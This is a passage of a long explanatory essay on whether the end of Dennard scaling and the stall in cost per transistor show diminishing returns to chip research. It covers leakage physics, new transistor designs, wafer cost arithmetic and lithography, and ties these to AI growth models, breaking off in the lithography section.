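# The end of Dennard scaling and the stall in cost per transistor as evidence of diminishing returns to chip research

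## The question and the terms needed to answer it

For about four decades from the mid-1960s, semiconductor companies improved chips mainly by making transistors smaller. Each shrink fit more transistors on a chip and made each one switch faster, use less power and cost less. The power benefit faded in the mid-2000s and, by several accounts, the cost benefit faded from about 2012. Chips kept improving, but engineers had to get more of the improvement from methods other than shrinking transistors.

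Researchers disagree about what this history shows about chip research. One reading is that it ran into steeply diminishing returns after 2005, because the easy improvements had gone and each further one took far more work. Another is that engineers met particular obstacles and then got round them with designs that relied less on the old way of shrinking transistors. The disagreement dates back to at least 2011, when the US National Academies published *The Future of Computing Performance*, subtitled "Game Over or Next Level?" The question has since become important to economists who model the growth of AI, because their forecasts depend on how much chips improve for each unit of research.

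### Transistors, wafers and process nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch, made of silicon in modern chips. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns the current between two other terminals on or off. Circuits of transistors do arithmetic and store data. Manufacturers build transistors by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that has measured 300 mm across in leading factories since about 2002. They print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, layer by layer, and then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. A die in its protective package is a chip. Some dies don't work because they have defects, and the yield is the share that do. Cost per transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it rises when wafers cost more or when yield falls.

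A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. According to the economist Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), the smallest dimension that a factory can reliably print usually shrinks by 30 percent from one node to the next. The same feature then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fit on a given piece of silicon. Nodes have names such as 28 nm (nanometres, or billionths of a metre), but these names no longer match the size of any feature on the chip, and two companies can use similar names for rather different technologies. Flamm notes that in early 2017 the Taiwanese company TSMC was reportedly making chips at a "10 nm" node in volume for Apple, while many in the industry thought that node was only half a node ahead of Intel's previous generation.

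TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Nvidia, for example, designs AI chips and pays TSMC to make them. The price of such a chip has to cover the foundry's charge for wafers and a share of the design cost, the one-time cost of designing and verifying the chip. It also includes the designer's profit. The price can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with the transistors.

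### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and performance per dollar

Moore's law began as an argument about how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, observed that in simple circuits the cost per component is almost inversely proportional to the number of components, because the same silicon and the same package hold more of them. Past some point, adding components raises the cost of each one, because a larger circuit has more places for a fatal defect and the yield drops. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

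The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this on little evidence, just five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's account of the forecast. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

Moore's law is the regularity that the number of transistors per chip that minimizes the cost of each transistor doubles at a steady interval. The law doesn't specify how fast that cost falls. As Flamm points out, calculating the cost per transistor from the count also requires assumptions about the cost of processing a wafer. If the processing cost per unit of area stays roughly constant and each new node halves the area of a transistor, cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year when nodes arrive every three years, and by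 almost 30 percent a year when they arrive every two.

The industry moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the mid-1990s, after an American research consortium had sponsored a shared roadmap setting out what equipment makers, material suppliers and chip companies should have ready and when. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014. By then Intel, the most aggressive adopter of new nodes, was heading for a gap of about four years between nodes. The unusually quick years after 1995 complicate any claim of a slowdown, because the 2010s look worse compared with them than with the 1980s.

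People now mostly leave out Moore's condition about minimum cost when they talk about Moore's law. Two engineers can therefore both know that new chips hold more transistors and that those transistors are no cheaper, yet disagree about whether the law still holds, because only one of them counts cost.

Dennard scaling is the rule, published by Robert Dennard and colleagues in 1974, that shrinking a transistor and its voltage by the same factor keeps power per unit of chip area constant. Moore had already remarked in 1965 that smaller dimensions would allow higher speed at the same power per unit area. While the rule held, a denser chip could also run faster without overheating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) places the end of Dennard scaling at around 2005, when processor clock speeds stalled near 4 GHz, or four billion cycles a second; *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data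 with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) places it at around 2006. Transistor counts kept climbing for years afterwards, so Moore's law in the everyday sense continued after Dennard scaling ended. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip.

AI growth models track performance per dollar, which is the number of operations per second that a dollar of chips buys. Neither rule measures this. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The research group Epoch AI gives an example in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and economic growth. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that then cost about $30,000, performs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. That is about 33 billion operations per second for each dollar, or about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year.

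Performance per dollar can grow faster or slower than transistor counts. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites an estimate by Davies and Sankaralingam for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They estimated that moving from a 12 nm to a 3 nm node improved transformer performance by at most 2.9 times, whereas three doublings would suggest an eightfold gain. They also found that specialised designs at 12 nm could outperform general-purpose designs at 7 nm by 2.5 times when running a trained model and by 2.2 times when training one. The eightfold comparison is somewhat doubtful, because Moore's law describes the number of transistors rather than their speed. The figures also leave out prices, but they show why evidence about transistors alone doesn't settle how performance per dollar has changed.

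### Three meanings of diminishing returns

A growth model needs a number for the returns to chip research because better chips feed back into research. Cheaper computation lets people run more AI systems, which can do some of the work of improving chips, and the improved chips make computation cheaper again. This loop speeds up if each round yields enough progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next, and dies away if it doesn't. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition: growth accelerates without limit if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one of its simulations, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere is enough to produce such growth within six years. Forecasts that tie progress to the calendar don't need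 a number for research returns, but they cannot be used to predict what happens when AI multiplies the research effort. In the older "biological anchors" forecast, for example, as Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* summarises it, performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches a maximum, regardless of research spending.

The phrase "diminishing returns" covers at least three different things, and the equation for chip progress in *GATE* helps to keep them apart:

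$$\text{growth rate of } H = \theta \, H^{-\phi} \, I^{\lambda} \, \Lambda(H)$$

H is performance per dollar and I is yearly spending on chip research. The constant θ sets the overall effectiveness of research. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when spending rises, and φ determines how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. The last factor, Λ, lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for physical limits.

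**Each improvement needs more effort than the last.** This is the case in which φ is positive, which economists call "fishing out" because the easy fish are caught first. Ignoring Λ for now, spending has to rise fast enough for I<sup>λ</sup> to keep pace with H<sup>φ</sup> if the growth rate is to hold steady. If, for illustration, φ is twice λ, then each time performance per dollar doubles, the industry must quadruple its yearly research spending for the next doubling to come as quickly. Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of research effort, falls throughout, even though the underlying relationship between effort and improvement stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites evidence of this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where the same rate of progress has required substantially more research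 labour over time.

Research can be very productive and still show diminishing returns of this sort. Modellers often summarise the returns to research with r, the number of times performance per dollar doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r were 5, one doubling of input would improve performance per dollar 32-fold, but each further 1% improvement would still take more research than the one before it.

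**Effort must rise faster than before to sustain the same progress.** In the equation, φ would increase relative to λ at some date. A doubling of performance that used to require four times the spending might now require eight times. This is the most natural meaning of "steeply diminishing returns after 2005", because only this meaning makes 2005 a turning point. An average r calculated over fifty years would then mix an easier period with a harder one, and would be too high for forecasting the years ahead.

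**Progress is nearing a ceiling.** A ceiling is the highest performance per dollar that a technology can reach under physical limits. *GATE* represents it with the factor Λ, which is the remaining distance to the ceiling divided by the distance at the start, both measured on a logarithmic scale. If the ceiling is ten doublings above the starting point, then after five doublings a given research effort yields half the growth it would without a ceiling, and at the ceiling no amount of research yields any growth.

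An industry halfway to its ceiling and an industry whose φ has just gone up can be hard to tell apart in data, because both will show research productivity falling faster than before. They differ in what happens next, which is what a growth model is used to predict. A limit on one method is also not necessarily a ceiling in this sense. Lowering voltages was one way to raise performance per dollar, but the height of the ceiling depends on all the ways physics allows.

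### The argument in four premises

To get from the two breakdowns to a forecast of steeply diminishing returns, one needs four premises. Each has a rival reading.

1. **Power and cost scaling broke down.** Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, and cost per transistor later stopped falling, or came close to it. Flamm found signs of a slowdown in the prices of memory chips, of chips made by foundries and of Intel's microprocessors. *The rival reading:* the power breakdown was real, but the stall in cost was partial or confined to some manufacturers, and Intel's own figures point the other way.

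2. **The breakdowns slowed performance per dollar.** Transistors matter to a growth model only through this quantity. In support, Flamm reports that the performance of general-purpose processors improved far more slowly after 2000 than in the late 1990s. *The rival reading:* AI chips have a different record from general-purpose processors, because their designers made up for the lost gains with specialised circuits, shorter numbers and better memory systems.

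3. **Slower growth of research effort does not explain the slowdown.** Progress depends on how much research an industry does as well as on how productive that research is. If companies had let their research budgets level off, progress would have slowed even with φ unchanged. *The rival reading:* part of the slowdown reflects research budgets that grew more slowly, or that went to aims other than performance per dollar, such as longer battery life in phones.

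4. **The cause will persist.** A forecast needs the lower returns to continue into the years it covers. *The rival reading:* each breakdown closed off one route to better chips, the industry paid a temporary price for changing course, and a model should not project that price forward.

The first three premises concern the past, and together they would support a worsening of the second kind, a higher φ after 2005. They would not establish a ceiling, which requires separate evidence about physical limits. Rejecting one of them would not show that chip research is free of diminishing returns. Someone who thinks that AI chips escaped the slowdown can still accept that each improvement has needed more effort than the last since records began.

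The optimistic conclusion also needs evidence that the gains can continue. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that transistor improvements no longer supply all of AI's efficiency gains, and that more now come from lower-precision arithmetic, memory design and better matching of hardware and software. Some of these gains may not be repeatable indefinitely. A designer who goes from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones has only two halvings left before reaching a single bit. If gains like that made up the shortfall after 2005, engineers did get round the obstacle, but they will not be able to keep doing so in the same way for long.

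## Why smaller transistors stopped saving power

A transistor uses power in two ways. It uses some each time it switches, and it leaks a little current even while it is off. Until the late 1990s the leakage was small enough to ignore in most processors, so nearly everything depended on the power used in switching. For one transistor this is

$$P = \alpha \, C \, V^2 f$$

C is the capacitance, the charge needed to raise the voltage on the transistor's output by one volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The formula includes the activity α, the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches, because most transistors on a chip are idle in any given cycle. Chip power depends on the square of the voltage, so it is more sensitive to voltage than to anything else in the formula.

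### Dennard's rules in numbers

Dennard's rules divide both lengths and voltages by the same factor, S. For one process node S is about 1.4, so both fall to about 0.7 of their previous values. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, which is why engineers also call this constant-field scaling.

The capacitance of a gate is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. The area falls to 0.49 of its old value and the thickness to 0.7, so the capacitance falls to 0.7. The wires between transistors get shorter too, and their capacitance falls by the same factor. The switching delay is the time it takes to move the necessary charge, which is capacitance times voltage. The charge falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the current that moves it falls to 0.7, so the delay falls to 0.7 and the clock can run 1.43 times as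 fast.

The table shows the power formula applied to one such shrink, with and without the voltage reduction. All figures are relative to the older node.

| Quantity | Voltage reduced (Dennard) | Voltage fixed, clock raised | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Supply voltage | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
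| Energy per switching cycle (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

Under Dennard's rules, each shrink lets a chip of the same size hold twice as many transistors and switch each of them 43 percent faster without giving off more heat. The chip performs 2.9 times as many switching operations per second for the same power and, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), at roughly the same cost per chip. If the voltage does not fall, the same shrink doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Even if the clock speed is not raised, the heat increases by 43 percent. Kogge's lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011), show that at a fixed voltage the smaller transistors could in principle switch about twice as fast, and that using all of that speed would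 raise the power density 2.9-fold per node.

Most of the energy saving came from lowering the voltage. Energy per switching cycle falls by a factor of S³, and V² accounts for S² of that. Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking a transistor saves energy only by reducing its capacitance.

The industry followed the textbook version of Dennard scaling for only about a decade. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper, Horowitz, Alon and other engineers from Stanford, Intel and IBM describe how manufacturers held the supply at 5 V through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just switched from nMOS circuits to CMOS. Power had become a serious problem for nMOS, with the last big chips giving off more than 10 watts, and a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. Only after this one-time saving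 was used up did manufacturers start lowering the supply voltage roughly in line with feature size, from the 0.5 micrometre generation until 130 nm, in the early 2000s.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on. Below it, an energy barrier stops most electrons from crossing. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, however, and a few always have enough to get over. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. To cut the leakage current tenfold, an engineer has to raise the threshold voltage by at least

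$$\frac{kT}{q} \ln 10 \approx 60 \text{ millivolts at room temperature}$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge on an electron. The size of the transistor doesn't appear in this expression, so making transistors smaller doesn't help. Processors also run hot, and at 100 °C the minimum is about 74 millivolts. Real devices do somewhat worse than the minimum. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, put a tenfold change in leakage at about 100 millivolts at high operating temperature. They also discussed running chips cold, which is one of the few ways to change the limit itself.

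Shrinking a transistor by Dennard's rules lowers a threshold of 0.30 V to 0.21 V, and that 90 mV drop raises its leakage roughly tenfold. The chip also now has twice as many transistors to leak. A tenfold increase was negligible when leakage was a millionth of total power, but a few such increases in a row make leakage significant.

A designer could lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold voltage unchanged, but this would reduce the current through a transistor that is on, which depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. If the supply falls from 1.0 V to 0.7 V while the threshold stays at 0.3 V, the excess falls from 0.7 V to 0.4 V. In the simple model that Kogge uses, where current grows with the square of the excess, the shrunken transistor is about 5 percent slower than the one it replaced, whereas Dennard's rules would have made it 43 percent faster.

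The supply and threshold voltages are tied together, and each desired speed has a best pair of values. Horowitz and colleagues report that at the best pair, leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching does. Reducing leakage below that level wastes energy, because the chip then needs a higher supply voltage to reach the same speed. The rise in leakage in the early 2000s was therefore partly deliberate, since engineers accepted more of it to reduce total power. Dennard and colleagues judged that high-performance chips had reached this optimum at the 90 nm generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 V. Lowering both voltages further would have increased total power for the same performance. Borkar (2003), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Continuing Moore's Law*, set the practical limit at the point where leakage makes up half of all power, and so equals switching power. He worked at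 Intel and wrote that its chips were already close to this limit. His limit is compatible with the 30 percent optimum, because Horowitz and colleagues found that energy use varies by less than 10 percent when leakage is between 20 and 100 percent of switching power.

At about the same time, a second leak appeared, through the insulator under the gate. This layer has to get thinner as the transistor shrinks, and the silicon dioxide that manufacturers used for it had become only a few atoms thick (about four atomic layers, according to Kogge). Electrons tunnel through a layer that thin, a quantum effect that also grows exponentially as the layer thins. IEEE Spectrum (2007) described the industry as having run out of atoms. Unlike the thermal limit on the threshold voltage, this limit depended on the choice of material.

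Variation between manufactured transistors was a third difficulty at low voltages, and it had less to do with fundamental physics. Dennard and colleagues reported a tenfold spread in leakage between devices, and designers had to set voltages high enough for the slowest and leakiest of them. Without this variation, a chip could run at the same speed with half the energy per operation. On-chip memory cells were the first to fail when the voltage dropped.

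Kogge estimates that the supply voltage fell as S<sup>0.7</sup> before 2004, slightly more slowly than Dennard prescribed, and only as S<sup>0.2</sup> afterwards. With a 0.7× shrink, the energy per operation therefore fell by 57 percent before 2004 and by 39 percent afterwards. His chart of switching energy shows a 330-fold improvement between 1988 and the 90 nm node, and a projected improvement of about 15-fold over the following two decades. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 blog post that fits curves to published device data, estimates that the energy per switch fell by about 41 percent a year in the earlier period and 20 percent a year in the later one. Both the chart and the blog post imply that energy efficiency kept improving after the slowdown, but doubled somewhat less than half as often as before.

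### How clock speeds used up the power budget

Horowitz and colleagues found that power density rose 30-fold while the industry was roughly following Dennard's scaling rules, which should have kept the heat from each square millimetre constant until voltage stopped falling. The main cause was that clock frequency doubled with each node, while gates got only about 1.4 times faster.

The extra clock speed came from chip design. The most important method was deeper pipelining, which splits each instruction into more, shorter steps so that less has to happen in each clock cycle. If everything else had followed Dennard's rules, doubling the clock speed with each node would have raised power density by 40 percent each time. Early CMOS chips used less power than a cheap fan and heat sink could handle, so designers had room to increase it, but only up to that limit.

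Chip designers were also using power inefficiently. Borkar estimated that each new generation of processor design had lost 20 to 30 percent in energy efficiency in pursuit of peak speed. Intel's Centrino laptop processor showed that much of this loss was avoidable. Running at 1.6 to 1.7 GHz, it matched a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 on integer arithmetic while using 22 watts instead of 60 to 70. Horowitz's team found that commercial processors from the previous 20 years differed more than tenfold in energy use per operation, even after correcting for differences in manufacturing technology.

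Some of the rapid improvement in chips during the 1990s came from letting their power use rise from a few watts to nearly a hundred. Nobody could have repeated that increase over another decade, whatever happened to the threshold voltage. Comparing the years before and after 2005 therefore overstates how much the productivity of chip research fell, because some of the earlier progress came from higher power use rather than research.

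The power limit became public in May 2004, when Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 line. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes the New York Times reporter John Markoff, who wrote that Intel had admitted hitting a "thermal wall", was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups and would also drop a related project called Jayhawk. Tejas would reportedly have drawn around 100 watts (CRN, *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). Borkar gives about 75 watts for the 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 of 2003. Shrinking that chip's transistors to fit twice as many, at the same voltage and with the usual increase in clock speed, would have taken it past 150 watts.

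Intel moved its engineers to dual-core processors and brought those chips forward by 12 to 18 months, as R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported. The company was not entirely candid about the reason. Its president, Paul Otellini, spoke of a power wall and a "right hand turn" in its plans but maintained that the 90 nm process had no power problem. A critic quoted in Internet News' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* replied that excessive power is a kind of problem if it forces a company to change its products.

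Clock speeds have hardly moved since. Kogge reproduces the 2013 edition of the industry's roadmap, which projected a maximum of 6.2 GHz for 2024, less than double the speed of that 2003 Pentium 4. In his data on the ten fastest supercomputers, clock speeds levelled off or fell from 2004, but total speed kept doubling about once a year because the number of cores rose sharply. This is only weak evidence that engineers got round the problem, since those machines were also getting larger and more expensive.

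### A limit that engineers saw coming

In the 1974 paper that set out the scaling rules, which the National Academies reprinted in 2011, Dennard's team wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were most worried about this weakness in memory chips, which depend on very low leakage.

Twenty-one years later, Davari (1995), writing with Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi, gave a much more specific warning. Their ten-year guideline for processors ended with transistors shorter than 0.1 micrometres running at 1 V, close to the voltage at which supplies did stall. They predicted that standby power would rise substantially as threshold voltages fell, and that power density would rise fourfold for anyone who pursued the highest speed. They expected leakage to stay manageable until about 2004, the year Intel gave up on Tejas. In *MOS Scaling* (1998), Intel engineers warned that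 without new methods the trends of the previous ten years would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to maintain, and they listed the thickness of the gate insulator among the limits.

In one respect, this foresight strengthens the pessimistic case about research productivity. The industry had thirty years of general warning and nearly ten of specific warning, and it spent heavily throughout, but it still found no replacement for falling voltages. Neither surprise nor a slight shortage of time can explain that failure.

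The industry's foresight also makes the timing of the slowdown harder to interpret. Research on new gate insulators began in the mid-1990s and reached products in 2007. For a decade, companies paid for that work without getting faster or cooler chips from it. A study that divides each year's progress by the same year's research spending would show productivity falling in the early 2000s and recovering later, even though the recovery was only the completion of one long project.

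The thermal limit is also not a case of fishing out, because it doesn't depend on how much research people have already done. The 60-millivolt limit already existed in 1974 and would have stopped voltage scaling near 1 V regardless of how efficiently the industry got there. In the equation from *GATE*, losing one of several routes to progress could appear as a one-time fall in θ, the overall effectiveness of research, while φ stayed the same. Progress would then be slower after 2005, but later improvements would not get harder any faster than earlier ones, and the long-run returns to research would be unchanged. A rise in φ would be a much worse sign for a forecast. The record of switching energy doesn't show which happened, because a single drop in the trend fits both. Settling the question would take evidence of whether progress kept slowing after the drop.

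Some experts expected progress to keep slowing. Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2005 that many of the "magic bullets" for saving energy without losing performance had already been found, and they wondered whether shortening transistors further would keep bringing strong returns. Mark Bohr of Intel was more optimistic. In a retrospective on Dennard's paper, quoted by Rambus, he wrote that engineers could no longer follow the letter of Dennard's law, but that its spirit was "alive and well" in new kinds of transistor. Intel sold those transistors, so his optimism is weaker evidence than what they achieved.

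### What the new transistors and multicore chips restored

**High-k insulators** solved the tunnelling problem. The capacitance of a gate depends on the thickness of its insulator and on the material's dielectric constant, written k or κ. A material with a higher constant can be several times thicker than silicon dioxide and still give the gate the same control over the current below. Dennard and colleagues had written in 2006 that insulator scaling was at an end unless such a material succeeded. Manufacturers settled on compounds of hafnium, and from 2007 the insulator could again get thinner in effect without heavy tunnelling. This is the clearest case of research removing a real obstacle, but voltages did not resume their fall because leakage over the thermal barrier remained.

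Strained silicon came a little earlier and made transistors faster. Engineers stretch or compress the silicon crystal slightly, which lets charge move through it more easily, so a transistor passes more current at the same voltage. Dennard and colleagues noted in 2006 that some of the speed gains then credited to scaling came from strain rather than from shorter channels and thinner insulators. A crystal can withstand only limited strain, so this method can't keep increasing speed indefinitely.

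In a very short transistor, the voltage on the output terminal also pulls on the energy barrier in the channel, the strip of silicon through which current flows. This weakens the gate's control, so changing the leakage tenfold takes more than the thermal minimum of 60 millivolts. Fin-shaped transistors, which Intel began selling in chips in 2012, improve control by raising the channel above the surface so that the gate covers it on three sides. The newest design, gate-all-around, covers all four sides, which reduces leakage further and increases the current when the transistor is on (PhoneArena, *TSMC's A16 process node will be ready for mass production*). These designs bring a transistor closer to the thermal minimum and allow slightly lower voltages, but they cannot take it below that minimum, and gate-all-around leaves no side of the channel uncovered for a later design to use.

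Designers stopped pursuing faster clocks and used the extra transistors to build **multicore chips**, which do more things at once. Borkar based the argument for this design on Pollack's rule, the observation that a processor's performance grows roughly with the square root of its complexity. Doubling the logic in one processor makes it about 40 percent faster. Using the same space for two smaller processors could raise performance by 70 to 80 percent if the software can divide its work between them.

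Power use also favors several slower cores over one fast one, because each gain in speed takes more energy as a chip approaches its limits. For a simple circuit at 90 nm, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small increase in performance takes about 60 times as much energy per operation at 1 V as at 0.55 V. Two slow cores can therefore do the work of one fast core with much less power. Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006 that, with a modest reduction in voltage, designers could fit four times as many processors on a chip at the 32 nm node as at 65 nm, each 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power. That is 5.3 times the throughput in two nodes, compared with about eight times under Dennard's original rules. On these figures, multicore designs could recover most of the throughput lost to the voltage stall, for programs that run well in parallel and if manufacturers could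 control variation between transistors.

Many programs don't run well in parallel, and for those the loss was permanent. This is one reason general-purpose processors have a weaker record than chips built for graphics or AI, which mostly repeat the same arithmetic on many numbers. Parallelism has diminishing returns even on those chips. Horowitz's team pointed out that each time a designer doubles the number of slower units, the energy saving is smaller than the time before. At the extreme, transistors running below their threshold voltage are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in an efficient low-voltage design, and save only half the energy per operation. Long before that point, it is cheaper to raise the voltage a little and build a smaller chip.

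Later forecasts that much of a chip would have to stay switched off, as "dark silicon", started from the same arithmetic. Designers also turned to circuits specialised for one kind of task. In 2003 Borkar expected these to be about ten times as efficient as general-purpose circuits, and AI chips have since relied on them heavily.

### Gate-all-around transistors and power from the back of the wafer

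Gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery are both arriving in the mid-2020s. Chips have always received power through wires on the front of the wafer, in the same layers that carry signals. As those layers get more crowded, the wires become thinner and their resistance rises, so the voltage drops on the way to the transistors. Designers have to supply a higher voltage to compensate, and power rises with the square of voltage. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side of the wafer, where they can be thicker, and leaves more room for signals on the front.

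Intel adopted gate-all-around transistors and backside power together in its 18A process and is shipping chips made with it, according to *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026). TSMC is introducing the two changes separately. Its N2 process, which entered volume production at the end of 2025, has gate-all-around transistors but still delivers power from the front. *TSMC's N2 Production Launch* (Hutcheson, 2026) describes N2 as a node designed to manage risk by changing one thing at a time, and gives 65 percent odds that it will prove a stepping stone to the next process, A16. TSMC first planned backside power for N2P, a refinement of N2, but later postponed it to A16, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*. In August, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026) reported that TSMC had finished developing and verifying A16 and would start volume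 production in the fourth quarter. In mid-November, Sean still listed the fourth-quarter start as a target.

By TSMC's own figures, N2 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than N3E, its 3 nm predecessor, for the same design at the same speed. For A16, TSMC claims 15 to 20 percent less power than N2P at the same speed, or 8 to 10 percent more speed at the same power, with transistors packed 8 to 10 percent more densely. By the arithmetic in the table above, a full 0.7× shrink under Dennard's rules would save 66 percent at the same speed, and one with the voltage fixed would save 30 percent. It would take five to seven steps with A16's power saving to reach 66 percent.

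The comparison is a little unfair because A16 is a smaller step than a traditional node. It packs transistors only 8 to 10 percent more densely, far short of a doubling, so most of the power saving must come from the better wiring. A16 improves on N2P mainly by moving the power wires to the back of the wafer, which manufacturers can do only once. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that backside power solves some problems but creates others that take chip designers extra effort.

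TSMC plans to begin volume production of A14, its next full node, in 2028, followed by A13 and A12 in 2029, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 did at the same stage. But TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node like this, build the factories and reach large volumes. On that schedule, work that begins on a new node in 2026 would reach large-scale production between 2031 and 2033, and measurements of chip research productivity have to allow for that delay.

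## What a transistor costs to make, and why newer wafers cost more

Voltages stopped falling because of one physical limit inside the transistor. The cost of a transistor depends on a whole factory, so its decline could slow for several unrelated reasons. Four quantities determine the cost:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{W}{A \times D \times Y}$$

W is the cost of processing a wafer, A is the wafer's usable area, D is the number of transistors per unit of area and Y is the yield. Shrinking transistors raises D. It also tends to raise W, because finer patterns take more work, and at first it lowers Y, because a new process starts out with more defects.

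### A worked example with two nodes

Suppose a wafer at an older node costs $10,000 and has 65,000 mm² of usable area, with 100 million transistors per mm² and a yield of 80 percent. It carries 5.2 trillion working transistors, so a billion of them cost $1.92. A newer node fits 150 million transistors into each mm² at the same yield, so a wafer carries 7.8 trillion working transistors. If the newer wafer costs $14,000, a billion transistors cost $1.79, 7 percent less than at the older node. If it costs $16,000, a billion cost $2.05, 7 percent more than at the older node.

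The break-even price is $15,000, because a 50 percent gain in density offsets at most a 50 percent rise in wafer cost. If the newer process yields only 70 percent working chips, the break-even price drops to $13,125.

In 2015 Intel published a chart of the same calculation for its own factories, with every quantity set to 1 at the 130 nm node to hide the dollar amounts, and Flamm read the values off it. Between 32 nm and 22 nm, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose 18 percent and density rose about 61 percent, which made each transistor about 27 percent cheaper. Intel's figures are open to dispute, and other companies reported much less favourable ones for the same years, but the example shows how processing cost and density combine. If density had risen only 15 percent, the same increase in processing cost would have made each transistor more expensive.

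### Why wafer costs used to rise slowly

Each node has needed more processing steps than the last. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. Yields improved over the same period, so the cost of a given area of working silicon stayed nearly constant. Yield improvements can't offset rising processing costs indefinitely, because yields can't exceed 100 percent. Raising the yield from 40 to 80 percent halves the cost of a working chip, but raising it from 80 to 100 percent reduces that cost by only 20 percent.

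Larger wafers also helped. Cleaning a wafer or growing a film on it takes about as long for a large wafer as for a small one, so a larger wafer spreads the cost over more chips. The change from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers multiplied the area by 2.25. In 2005 Intel expected a similar change, to 450 mm, at the 22 nm node. It reached that node in 2012 on 300 mm wafers, and by 2018 Flamm considered it highly uncertain whether 450 mm wafers would ever be adopted.

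A 450 mm wafer is physically possible, but equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory, and they had few customers left to pay for it. Intel predicted in 2012 that by 2016 only three companies would make enough logic chips to justify a leading-edge factory. Larger wafers also save little on lithography, the printing of patterns with light, because the machine exposes a wafer one small field at a time.

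Based on Intel's figures, costs began to climb faster in roughly 2014, when the processing cost per unit of area rose 29 percent at the 14 nm node. From 130 nm to 22 nm, it had risen by 9 to 18 percent at each node. The increase per node was therefore no worse in the 2000s than in the earlier period, when costs rose 5.5 percent a year, or 17 percent over a three-year node cycle, even with savings from larger wafers.

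### Repeated patterning and extreme-ultraviolet light

In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), who ran manufacturing at Intel, attributed the acceleration to more complex processing, more advanced tools and extra steps. Lithography was probably the largest contributor.

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and focuses the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest repeated lines that it can print in one exposure have a pitch, the distance from one line to the next, of

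$$\text{minimum pitch} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\text{NA}}$$

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The best machines of the early 2010s used a wavelength of 193 nm and reached an aperture of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. That gives a minimum pitch of 71 nm, and factories in practice needed about 80 nm. The 28 nm node was roughly the last to stay above that limit.

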